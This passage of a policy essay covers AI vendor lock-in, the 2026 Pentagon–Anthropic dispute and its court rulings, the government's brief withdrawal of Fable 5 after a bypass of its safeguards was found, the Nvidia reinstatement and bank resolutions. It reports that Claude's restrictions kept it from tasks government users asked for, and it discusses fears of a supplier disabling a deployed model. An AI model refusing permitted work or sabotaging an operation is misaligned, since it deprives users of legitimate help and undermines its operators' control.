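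More capable AI could also deepen lock-in. A model that only reads claims is fairly easy to replace. An AI agent that has worked in the ministry for two years may hold passwords to dozens of systems, keep notes on unusual cases and rely on tools that only its maker sells. Goodwin and Salem observe that AI companies sell general intelligence rather than a defined service, which encourages officials to hand over more and more decisions. They propose that civil servants design and develop the government's own AI tools. Officials who can build such tools would also be better able to test a replacement, even if the government kept buying its models.

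### Near-free offers and rules against lock-in

Google and xAI soon copied the $1 offers that OpenAI and Anthropic made in August 2025. Google charged federal agencies 47 cents each for its Gemini models, and xAI charged 42 cents for 18 months. These low prices let agencies try several models, which helps prevent lock-in if they actually use more than one.

The danger is that the supplier can raise its price when the offer ends, because switching would be expensive. Suppose an agency has 50,000 employees, and each would need four hours of training, at $60 an hour, to switch to a rival's product. Retraining them would cost $12 million, so the supplier could charge up to $12 million more than the rival over the next contract before switching saved the agency money. It could charge even more if the agency had built its own tools around the product.

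In April 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to guard against becoming dependent on a supplier when they buy AI. Contracts should let agencies move their data and models elsewhere, require the supplier to pass on the knowledge needed to run the system, and state prices and licence rights clearly. The instructions took effect that autumn, after agencies had begun accepting AI companies' $1 offers. They also exempt national security systems. The Pentagon's attempt to remove Claude in 2026 suggests that losing a model could do the most harm in those systems.

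A right to move data is useful only if another system can read it. Every year, the benefit ministry could ask for a full copy of its data and have a rival supplier use it to process a sample of old claims. Both the ministry and its current supplier would then know how long a switch would take.

### What a second supplier costs

The Pentagon has often had to decide whether competition is worth paying for. In 2019 it gave Microsoft a cloud contract worth up to $10 billion over ten years. After a long legal fight with Amazon, the Pentagon cancelled the contract and in December 2022 divided similar work among Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. For the F-35 fighter, it spent about $3 billion on developing a second engine, then cancelled the project in 2011 because finishing it would have cost nearly as much again. Three years later an engine fire grounded the whole fleet, which had no alternative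 engine.

A government that pays for two products may still end up with one supplier. Less than two years after the Air Force readmitted Boeing as a competitor to Lockheed, the companies merged their rocket businesses into a joint venture, United Launch Alliance. The government still had two rockets, but it could no longer punish one manufacturer by giving work to the other. It also paid the venture roughly $1 billion a year to stay ready to launch, and did not phase out these payments until several years after SpaceX began competing for military missions in 2015.

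The benefit ministry could give a quarter of its claims to a second supplier. If the main supplier then closed, only three-quarters of payments would stop, at a cost of $150 million a month. Over the three months needed to switch, L would be $450 million instead of $1.8 billion. If the chance of losing the main supplier for any reason were 5% a year, the arrangement would save an expected $67.5 million a year, before counting any offences it deterred. That would justify paying $40 million a year for it, although the treasury would see that expense in every budget and the savings only if the main supplier failed.

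## What the United States did to Anthropic in 2026

The Pentagon had contracts with four AI developers when it came into dispute with Anthropic in early 2026. Anthropic's contract, from July 2025, was worth up to $200 million over two years. The American government excluded the company from military work in February and March, and in June it made the company withdraw its two most advanced models. These two episodes are the best evidence so far of whether a government will act against a company whose AI it uses when doing so also harms the government.

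### The dispute over "all lawful uses"

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Judge Rita Lin sets out this history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

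Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI allows forms of surveillance that existing law does not address. The Pentagon objected to a supplier deciding which lawful operations its product could be used for. A Pentagon spokesman denied that the department wanted to conduct mass surveillance of Americans or develop weapons that work without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If that was true, the two sides disagreed mainly about who should have the final say over how the military used Claude.

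On 24 February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Amodei three days to accept. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions. The second threat implied that the military needed Claude, which is hard to reconcile with treating it as too dangerous to use. Hegseth also told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other vendors, which would make L small and the threat of exclusion credible. But if he had been sure of that, he would have had little reason to consider compulsion.

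Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products immediately, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. On 3 March he formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. The Pentagon had never given an American company this label, according to the R Street Institute.

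### How the government stopped using Claude

Many civilian agencies stopped using Claude within days. The federal personnel office blocked it on the day of Trump's order, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. On 2 March the health department told its staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". The department was trying to work out its own L after the president had made the decision, much as officials had done with SpaceX. The speed suggests that few civilian agencies needed Claude for anything urgent, though they may not have publicised the problems they had.

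On 5 March the Pentagon ordered its units to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, by 1 September. The United States had gone to war with Iran the day after Trump's order, and the military was using platforms that contained Claude. Until they finished removing it, the Pentagon would depend on a company it had just dismissed. Trump had tried to deal with this by threatening Anthropic with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help with the change, although Amodei had already offered to help.

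Anthropic also had little power to retaliate. It supplies the Pentagon with a finished model and cannot see, alter or switch off the copy running on military systems. The Pentagon therefore had much of the protection that a tested copy in escrow would give the benefit ministry. Anthropic could refuse to supply newer models, but it could not stop an operation already using Claude.

OpenAI almost immediately signed a contract to supply the Pentagon's classified systems, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. It is unclear how much of Claude's work OpenAI's models have taken over. Anthropic's clearance for top-secret work had taken 18 months, so the Pentagon could not have switched quickly to a company that still needed the same vetting.

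Even so, the government never broke with Anthropic completely. Emil Michael, the under secretary who wrote the memo justifying the designation, emailed Amodei on 4 March that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing contract terms. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software, and the National Security Agency and NASA reportedly began using it soon afterwards. By July the administration had softened its ban to permit some federal use, as Goodwin and Salem note. Other companies could replace Claude for most purposes, but officials came back to Anthropic when it offered an ability they thought they could not easily get elsewhere.

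The email and the talks about Mythos support Goodwin and Salem's suspicion that officials did not really consider Anthropic's products dangerous. Lock-in may still explain why the Pentagon wanted 180 days to remove Claude. Huamani (2026) reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that a court ruled on 25 September that the Pentagon could continue the removal. The deadline had passed more than three weeks earlier, so the removal may have taken longer than planned.

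### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts. Lin ruled on the first designation on 27 August. The law behind that designation concerns the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. The government's entire justification was a four-page memo in which Michael warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation, and that the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" had raised the risk.

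By the time Lin ruled, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are hard to inspect, and it no longer relied on the claim that Anthropic had secret access to deployed models. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust a company that criticised it so publicly. Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech and denied it a hearing beforehand. She accepted that the Pentagon could buy its AI from any company it liked. Her ruling also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to military contractors, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

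The second designation rested on a 2018 law on the security of federal purchasing, and Anthropic challenged it in the federal appeals court in Washington. In April the court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. It contrasted the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with the danger of judges managing the military's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one.

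Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the Pentagon considered necessary and permitted by the contract. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic's restrictions had already prevented Claude more than once from doing what government users asked. The majority also found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because of the company's opinions on regulation.

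Lin had examined one of the refusals that the government cited, which happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. The incident shows that a model's safeguards can get in the way of legitimate government work, which matters more in a war, but it is weak evidence that Anthropic would sabotage anything.

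Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Her opinion rested on the 2018 law's definition of a supply-chain risk, according to the Clearinghouse, and she evidently thought Anthropic fell outside it. She had sharply criticised Hegseth's decision at the hearing in May, while Katsas and Rao had stressed how unpredictable AI models are (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). The courts may have disagreed partly because the two laws are worded differently. The 2018 law covers manipulation by any person, whereas the law Lin applied requires an adversary.

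On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely, because since 2018 the full court has reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the executive. For now, the Pentagon can bar Claude from its systems and from the work contractors do for it, but under Lin's ruling contractors can still use Claude for everything else.

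Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business. Its Pentagon contract was worth at most about $8 million a month, so most of that loss must have come from other customers. A label that drives away private customers costs the government very little but punishes a company far more than losing one contract would, and it can do so before any court has decided whether the label is lawful.

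### The order to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released two new models on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 was for general use, while Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, went only to a small group of organisations that use it to defend computer systems. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including its foreign employees, from using both models. Anthropic could not check every customer's nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone.

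The government acted after learning that Amazon's researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Lawfare, David Sacks described the result as the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique had revealed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. It argued that applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases.

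The order did the government little harm, partly because the models had been on sale for only three days. Nobody had built an important public service around them, and customers could return to Anthropic's older models. L was therefore close to zero, although Anthropic had become a major supplier. A government that controls the release of new models can act before it depends on them, as Kydland and Prescott recommend in their flood plain example. Withdrawing the same model two years later could be much harder.

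### Why the government lifted the order

Anthropic complied on the day it received the order and began working with officials on a fix. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks dangerous ones. The classifier stops Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless programming requests more often. The government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. It ended the restrictions on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

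Anthropic also committed to give the government earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards, and to provide staff to help test them. It will quickly report serious ways around its safeguards, and set aside computing power and research teams for joint work. Anthropic describes some of this as an extension of what it already did, so it is hard to tell how much it conceded under pressure. The government does not seem to have given up any power to issue a similar order.

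The new classifier may not be the whole reason the order ended. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* quotes an Axios report in which an official said Fable 5 had to stay locked until the government had strengthened its own defences, possibly within weeks. Sacks wrote that the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the problem so that Fable 5 could return "as soon as possible", according to InfoQ (2026). Both accounts fit an order that lasted 18 days. Sacks's remark is also consistent with the government wanting to limit the damage to an important industry, but it does not prove that motive.

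Anthropic's different responses in February and June fit the earlier comparison of how long each side can hold out. In February, complying would have meant giving up the two restrictions, which Amodei considered essential to the company's purpose. The company also had time to go to court while most of its customers kept using Claude. In June it lost its best products everywhere at once and could get them back by training a classifier. A government is more likely to get its way when it asks for something the company can easily give up.

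### Licensing without a licensing law

On 2 June, ten days before the export order, Trump had told agencies to design a voluntary system in which companies would show the government their most advanced models before release. He stated in the order that it did not authorise compulsory licensing. The Center for American Progress argues that the action against Anthropic turned the voluntary system into a licensing system in practice, because other companies could now see what might happen if they refused a request. On 26 June OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Officials approved a wider release in July.

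The administration finished its framework in August but did not publish it. In October, Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models the framework covered, who could read it, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. A company cannot easily obey rules it has not seen, and the public cannot check whether officials apply them evenly.

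The legal basis for the export order was also uncertain. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that it is unsettled whether a company exports anything when a foreigner sends a question to its model and receives an answer. No court ruled on this before the government lifted the order. If Anthropic had spent months challenging the order, Fable 5 might have been out of date by the time the company won.

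Selective enforcement, or applying a rule to some companies but not to others that did the same thing, is a particular danger in a secret system. According to Lawfare, the government reportedly had no plans to apply similar export controls to other models with comparable hacking abilities, and Just Security found it unclear why officials had singled out Anthropic. The government soon restricted a rival's model too, OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which weakens the charge of selective enforcement. But OpenAI received a request before its launch, while Anthropic received an order that withdrew products its customers were already using.

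The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning research group, accepts that the export order may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same, but it worries that nobody outside the government can tell whether the order was legitimate. A president could approve one company's model and delay a competitor's because the president's family had invested in the first company. State ownership would create a similar temptation. If the government owned 5% of OpenAI, an order that sent Anthropic's customers to OpenAI would increase the value of the government's shares.

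### Coercion and law enforcement

The two episodes are evidence against the strongest version of the pessimistic view, because the government acted against a major AI supplier, in the first case on the eve of a war. The view remains plausible for companies that are harder to replace, such as SpaceX, whose contracts Trump threatened to end in 2025 but kept. Politics may also explain the different treatment, since Musk had been Trump's ally, while Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company".

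Neither episode was an ordinary case of law enforcement. A company is free to refuse a contract term, and the Pentagon could have bought from someone else. Hegseth did not use debarment, which would have required proof of misconduct. In June the government said Fable 5 was dangerous, but it does not seem to have accused Anthropic of breaking the law by releasing it. The cases show that the government can coerce an AI company whose products it can easily replace. They are much weaker evidence of whether it would punish one for breaking privacy or fraud law.

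The government's motives probably made it readier to act than it would be in an ordinary case. Lin concluded that officials wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for its "arrogance", and three other suppliers were watching. In the earlier comparison, B was large because the president and the defence secretary cared about their authority over every supplier. A privacy regulator who wanted to punish the misuse of medical files could not count on the same support. Ministers might oppose the penalty if the company had cooperated on military matters.

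### The danger of arbitrary punishment

Some critics conclude that the greater danger is a government that can punish AI companies at will. Anthropic argued in its request for a rehearing that the appeals ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). A company that fears this power may drop safety limits or keep quiet about a dangerous government project. The public would then lose one of the few outside checks on how officials use AI.

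Arbitrary punishment can also make the law less effective. Suppose the benefit ministry's supplier would gain $300 million by misusing the medical files, but would face a 15% chance of losing its $3 billion licence. The expected loss is $450 million, so the company should obey the law. But if a company that obeys still has an 8% chance of losing its licence for annoying a minister, obeying lowers the risk by only seven percentage points, which is worth $210 million. The company would then gain by misusing the files, and might gain even more by flattering the minister.

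Supporters of the Pentagon reply that this was a purchasing decision about a supplier that soldiers had to rely on. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) agrees with Lin that officials cannot end judicial review just by citing national security. But Thayer argues that a company's right to criticise the government and decline its business does not entitle it to keep control over lawful military uses of a vital product. Katsas similarly wrote that the president and the defence secretary must balance the risks. If a model could refuse an order in battle, the Pentagon should not have to wait for proof of sabotage before replacing it.

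The reply justifies removing Claude from military systems, but not barring contractors from using it in unrelated work or stopping the Treasury from using it. Those measures added to the punishment without making military systems safer. Lin's ruling separates the two kinds of measure fairly well, since it lets the Pentagon choose its suppliers but not penalise the rest of a critic's business.

The two sides are closer on dangerous models. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a clear, fair process set out in law. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to consider a temporary power to restrict models, with public disclosure and court review. The courts would also have to act faster than they did in 2026. Lin's final ruling came six months after Trump's ban, whereas the export order lasted only 18 days.

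## What the United States did about Nvidia in November 2026

Five months after making Anthropic withdraw two models, the same administration helped the chief executive of Nvidia get his job back while investigators were still asking how Nvidia's chips had reached China. Nvidia sells chips rather than AI models, but its case is a fair test of whether dependence makes a government lenient towards AI companies, because most of them need its chips and it makes up a large part of the stock market.

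No investigation has established any wrongdoing by the chief executive, Jensen Huang.

### The Megaspeed inquiries

The export rules for advanced chips are hard to enforce outside the United States because a company in a third country can buy the chips legally and then send them on to China. American investigators suspect that Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore, did this with Nvidia's chips. *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查* (黃, 2026) reports that Megaspeed denies breaking any law and has hired outside lawyers to investigate.

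The Department of Justice (2026) published a short history of the case with the Commerce Department, which enforces the export rules. Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. The next month Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American and Singaporean officials inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. By early December 2026 it had announced no charges.

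Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) summarises allegations by unnamed officials, published in the New York Times, about what happened next. In August 2025 Nvidia's general counsel reportedly wrote to the Commerce investigators and said that an under secretary, Jeffrey Kessler, had permitted the contact. The investigators declined to meet. Kessler told them to handle the case "strictly by the book", and Commerce later paused its work at the Justice Department's request. Singapore's government says it asked for American help that September and received little.

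If this account is right, Nvidia tried to talk to the investigators but got no leniency from them. The lack of action against Megaspeed is more puzzling. Commerce keeps an Entity List of foreign companies that Americans may not supply without a licence, and 黃 noted in mid-November that Megaspeed was still not on it. The American government does not depend on Megaspeed, and Nvidia had already stopped selling to it, so L would have been close to zero. Prosecutors may have wanted Commerce to wait, or officials may have hoped to avoid drawing attention to Nvidia. President Trump said of the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, "He might have delayed it."

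The two departments point out that prosecutors have charged 17 people in six investigations with smuggling billions of dollars' worth of chips. Prosecuting smugglers carries very little risk for the government, but it could suffer a great deal if it prosecuted Nvidia.

### Huang's resignation and return

On 12 November Nvidia announced that Huang had resigned as chief executive and as a director. It gave no reason, but news organisations had reported that he had a relationship with Megaspeed's former chief executive, whom American officials suspect of working for Chinese intelligence. China denies this. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, became interim chief executive. The shares fell by as much as 14% when trading opened and were down about 4% by midday, according to Inquisitr's *Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia names Colette Kress interim CEO* (2026). AI shares fell further over the following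 week.

The board's chairman, Harvey Jones, told investors on 17 November that the directors did not intend to bring Huang back. On Sunday 22 November, Trump wrote that he hoped they would, and the board met that night. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Board Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO After Trump Pressure* (2026) summarises a New York Times report that Vice President JD Vance worked over the weekend to secure the assurances the board needed that the administration did not consider Huang a threat to national security and that he was not facing criminal charges. *Why Donald Trump believed he needed to get Jensen Huang back* (Madhani and Rugaber, 2026) reports that Lutnick, whose department had opened the Megaspeed investigation, also helped persuade the directors.

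The board voted unanimously on 23 November to reinstate Huang. Nvidia said that "input from senior levels of the United States government" had made the directors confident that his return posed no national security risk. Trump told CNBC, "I convinced them."

Nvidia's shares rose 34% that day, and the S&P 500 rose 4.7%. If Nvidia still made up about 7% of the index, as it did at the end of 2025, its shares account for roughly 2.4 points of that rise, or about half. The rest came from other companies, so investors seem to have regarded Huang's absence as a danger to much of the market.

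The episode also suggests a risk for a state that removes a company's managers, even if the company's services continue. Nvidia's board had expected operations, customer commitments and new products to continue uninterrupted under Kress, and the company reported its results on schedule, but savers still lost money. A receiver who replaced the managers of a company this large might keep every service running and still cause a fall in share prices that the government would want to reverse.

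### What the assurances rested on

The Justice Department did not formally investigate Huang before clearing the way for his return, according to Reuters' *US Justice Dept did not open probe into Huang before reinstatement* (2026). The attorney general, Todd Blanche, relied instead on investigations of two of Nvidia's customers, Megaspeed and Super Micro Computer. Reuters' sources said those investigations had found no evidence that Huang knowingly passed sensitive technology to China or acted as its agent. They added that this conclusion could change as the investigations continued. Spy agencies had gathered information about Megaspeed's former chief executive but found nothing to justify a counterintelligence investigation of Huang.

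This evidence has some weight, because investigators who trace smuggled chips have to examine how the buyer got them, and Nvidia gave them documents and interviews. But Nvidia was not a target, so the investigators had less reason to ask what its managers knew, and some of their evidence came from Nvidia itself. Steve Cash, a former CIA officer who leads a group of former security officials, called the lack of a formal investigation "alarming, if unsurprising".

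After Huang's resignation, Blanche had said that the FBI was "looking into" the reports and had reached no conclusions. On 24 November he repeatedly declined to explain how the administration had since decided that Huang was not a threat, but said he had no reason to call Nvidia "anything other than a good corporate citizen". Trump was a little more careful, telling CNBC that the government had given the board assurances "at least with everything we know".

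### Why the president intervened

Trump and his officials gave two main reasons, the economy and the race with China. When CNBC asked whether the fall in Nvidia's shares had influenced him, Trump answered, "Probably so, but the bigger impact was the long term" (Gioino, 2026, *'Totally involved'*). He feared that a Chinese company might hire Huang, and said of the security concerns, "No, it's a threat to lose him." *Trump's "too big to fail" push to restore Nvidia's CEO* (Curi, Caputo and Isenstadt, 2026) quotes a person familiar with the discussions as saying "Jensen is too big to fail". It also reports that Trump and Vance valued Huang as a champion of open models, which they saw as cheaper for Americans and easier to control than those of OpenAI and Anthropic.

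The president's fear for the economy is close to what the pessimistic view predicts, and presidents rarely admit to such a fear. Some economists did worry that growth would slow if the market kept falling. The China argument is harder to assess, because the United States restricts chip exports to stay ahead of China. An official who took competition with China seriously could equally have wanted a full investigation before Huang returned.

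Other explanations are possible. Huang was a trusted adviser to the White House and a large donor to Trump's ballroom project. According to Curi and colleagues, his allies also told Trump that hostile officials in the intelligence agencies were persecuting him. *Jensen Huang faces Congress behind closed doors and under oath* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a New York Times finding of a dozen ties between Trump's family and Nvidia.

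Trump also owned Nvidia shares worth between $12.5 million and $58 million at the end of 2025. If they were worth the same just before the announcement, the day's rise added about $4 million to $20 million to their value. The White House says outside managers run the portfolio without direction from Trump or his family, and Gioino notes that Trump's financial disclosures contain no evidence that he directed any trades. Richard Painter, a White House ethics lawyer under President George W. Bush, objects that such holdings can still give a president a reason to favour policies that raise the shares' value.

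In an earlier deal, Trump secured for the government 15% of Nvidia's revenue from selling older chips to China, according to Madhani and Rugaber. Under such terms, a penalty that cut those sales by $10 billion would cost the government $1.5 billion. This is the same conflict of interest as owning shares, and it arises in the trade that the export rules are meant to control.

The most innocent explanation is that Trump believed the attorney general. If there was no evidence that Huang had broken the law, Trump was helping a manager he admired rather than sparing an offender. Curi and colleagues quote an official who argued that the intelligence never established that Huang was compromised or had knowingly violated American law. This would explain why the administration was willing to reassure the board, but not why Trump campaigned for Huang's return, since a government with no evidence against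 Huang could simply have answered the board's questions.

These motives are compatible, and no public evidence shows how much each mattered. Comparing Nvidia with Anthropic does not help much, because Anthropic was both easier to replace and out of favour with the president. SpaceX is a more useful comparison because Trump kept its contracts in 2025 while he was quarrelling with Musk. This suggests that dependence can protect a company even without the president's friendship.

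### The inquiries that continued

The reinstatement did not end any of the known investigations. The Justice Department is still investigating Megaspeed and is separately reviewing some of Nvidia's business deals under competition law. The Securities and Exchange Commission is investigating whether Nvidia misled investors, according to Newsroom America's summary of a Wall Street Journal report. American states are also asking whether Nvidia evaded the export rules, according to CBS News' *A look at the investigations involving Nvidia, Jensen Huang and Megaspeed* (2026).

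A committee of Nvidia's independent directors is examining whether a foreign intelligence service targeted Huang. The board has created another committee to oversee export compliance and is looking for a chief compliance officer. Trump wrote that Nvidia should continue investigating its own compliance with the export rules, according to *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (Orton, 2026).

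Congress moved fastest, and on 1 December the leaders of two House committees questioned Huang in private for almost 12 hours. He said that Nvidia had complied with all export laws and had not knowingly diverted chips to China, but he often answered that he did not know or could not recall, according to Associated Press' *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang wraps marathon 12-hour interview, but leaves lawmakers frustrated* (2026). Both Republican chairmen said they were dissatisfied. One of them, Brian Mast, had expected Huang to claim executive privilege to keep conversations with Trump secret. Michael McCaul, a senior Republican on Mast's committee, had called Trump's push for reinstatement a national security risk in itself.

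Two days later Huang testified publicly to the Senate Banking Committee. "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," he said, but he maintained that Nvidia had obeyed the rules. Both can be true, because a customer can smuggle chips without the manufacturer's knowledge. Huang also revealed that Trump had called him twice while he was out of office, and that Vance had offered to make officials available to reassure the board (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). The committee has authorised a subpoena for Lutnick if he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

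Warren accused Huang of lying to the public and to investors, and "perhaps" to regulators. The committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, told Huang it did not matter "how indispensable you or others think you are" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Senators can say this more easily than prosecutors can act on it, because a hearing imposes no penalty. But Congress can make leniency more embarrassing by publishing what it finds.

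### Assurances before an investigation ends

The administration's assurances do not give Huang or Nvidia immunity from prosecution, but bringing charges may now be harder. Blanche would have to contradict what he told the president, and investors who bought shares after 23 November would blame the government for their losses. Officials can also estimate roughly, from the jump in share prices, how far they might fall if Huang were removed again. A junior prosecutor who finds a suspicious email would know all this, as well as what the president wants.

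In the HSBC case, officials worried about the economic harm of a prosecution after investigators had gathered the evidence, whereas officials reassured Nvidia's board while the investigation was still under way. To avoid this problem, a government could tell a company only that an investigation is open and that it will not comment on the result. Nvidia's board would then have had to judge the risk for itself, and might have waited.

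None of this proves that prosecutors have spared Nvidia, because nobody has shown that the company or Huang broke a law, and there may be nothing to punish. If the investigations end without charges, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether Nvidia was innocent or was spared, unless the Justice Department explains whom it investigated and what it found. Criminal charges against Nvidia would be strong evidence against the pessimistic view.

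A fine would be a better test of enforcement than a prosecution, because it would not interrupt the supply of chips. If investigators found that Nvidia had broken the export rules and the Commerce Department did not even fine it, fear of harming the economy would be a weak justification.

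## Whether takeover powers have worked when tried

Nvidia's shares fell while its chief executive was out of office, although the company kept working normally. There is much more evidence from cases where governments removed the people in charge of a vital company. Since 2001 European and American authorities have taken over, or forced the sale of, several banks, a railway, an energy supplier, a large contractor and a steelworks. The services nearly always continued, but the length and cost of the takeovers varied far more.

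### A bank sold overnight

In early June 2017, customers of the Spanish bank Banco Popular withdrew so much money that the bank was about to run out of cash. On 6 June the European Central Bank declared it failing or likely to fail. By the next morning the Single Resolution Board, the EU authority for failing banks, had sold it to Santander, a larger Spanish bank, for one euro (Single Resolution Board, 2017), and its branches opened as usual.

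The bank's investors bore the losses, which an independent valuer had put at €2 billion, or €8 billion if conditions worsened, according to CaixaBank Research. Shareholders and holders of the bank's riskier bonds lost everything. FROB (2017), the Spanish authority that carried out the sale, said the sale had no impact on public finances. EU law also protects investors from doing worse in a resolution than in an ordinary insolvency. The Single Resolution Board later concluded that Popular's investors would not have done better in insolvency. The EU's General Court dismissed the leading challenges in 2022.

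Popular's resolution plan was to turn some of its debts into shares, which would have given the bank more capital but not the cash it needed by morning. Santander could supply the cash at once, and it already ran the same kinds of accounts and loans. Without a willing buyer, the authorities would have found it much harder to deal with the bank that night.

### Plans that officials set aside

Silicon Valley Bank failed on Friday 10 March 2023, and Signature Bank followed that Sunday. The FDIC must normally choose the cheapest way to deal with a failed bank, so depositors may lose some of their money above the $250,000 insured limit. Officials feared such losses would start runs on other banks, so they used a legal exception to protect every deposit. Customers could access their money again on Monday, and the FDIC sold most of Silicon Valley Bank to a competitor about two weeks later.

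The Congressional Research Service's *Bank Failures* (2026) puts the cost of protecting the uninsured deposits at $16.7 billion, which the FDIC charged to 110 other banks. The two failed banks had held about $231 billion of uninsured deposits at the end of 2022, so the exception spared those depositors an average loss of roughly 7%. It did not protect shareholders or bondholders. The exception may have prevented a wider run, but the other banks might have survived without it.

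The government has never used Title II. It may have been reasonable not to use it for Silicon Valley Bank's parent company in 2023. GAO's *Financial Company Bankruptcies* (2025) reports that FDIC officials said they could have used Title II if the parent's bankruptcy had threatened financial stability, but that a regional bank's parent usually owns little besides the bank that could pose such a threat. But the FDIC may not have been ready for a larger case. Its inspector general found in 2023 that it had not consistently focused on preparing to use Title II, and made 17 recommendations. By March 2025 the agency had fully addressed seven, and it warned that staff cuts could affect the timing of the rest.

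Switzerland did have a plan for Credit Suisse, its second-largest bank, which lost its customers' confidence the same month. Regulators could have written off the bank's shares and converted some of its bonds into new shares. International regulators later judged that the Swiss could have carried out this plan. But the Swiss finance minister feared it would set off an international financial crisis, and on 19 March the government used emergency powers to arrange a merger with the bank's rival UBS instead.

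The bank stayed open, and the state lost no money on the merger. The state had promised to cover up to 9 billion Swiss francs of UBS's losses and to guarantee up to 100 billion francs of central bank loans, but UBS gave up both protections that August. Shareholders normally lose everything before bondholders lose anything. Here, shareholders received UBS shares worth about 3 billion francs, while the regulator, FINMA, cancelled 16.5 billion francs of bonds designed to absorb losses in a crisis.

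The Federal Administrative Court's *Press release regarding judgment B-2334/2023* (2025) explains that, to write off the bonds, FINMA relied partly on a provision the government had added to its emergency ordinance on the day of the merger. In October 2025 the court ruled that the write-off had no legal basis. JURIST's *Switzerland court rules 20 billion Credit bonds write-off unlawful* (2025) reports that the court found the new provision unconstitutional. It also found that Credit Suisse still had enough capital in March 2023, so the condition for a write-off under the bonds' terms had not been met. FINMA appealed. IISD's *Switzerland faces ISDS claims over Credit Suisse AT1 bond write-off* (2026) reports that foreign bondholders have also sent Switzerland at least nine notices of claims under investment treaties. The case was still before the Federal Supreme Court in March 2026, when the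 judges refused to show three investors FINMA's confidential discussions with UBS.

If the bondholders win, a rescue that seemed to cost the state nothing could become very expensive. Popular's investors also sued, but they had to challenge a law that was already in force when they lost their money.

American officials also improvised in 2008. Congress had written the systemic risk exception for failed banks, but officials used it to guarantee assets at Citigroup, which was still open, and to justify two programmes that healthy banks could join. Congress ruled out such uses in 2010. In the largest cases, officials have tended to choose whatever seemed least likely to frighten markets at the time, even when they had prepared a different plan.

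### Railtrack, Carillion and Bulb

Outside banking, finding a buyer has usually taken longer, so the state has had to pay for the service in the meantime. Railtrack owned Britain's railway tracks and signals. In October 2001, according to the parliamentary record (Hansard, 2001), the transport secretary told the High Court that the company would be short of £700 million by 8 December and £1.7 billion by the end of March. The court appointed administrators under a special law for railways, and the trains kept running.

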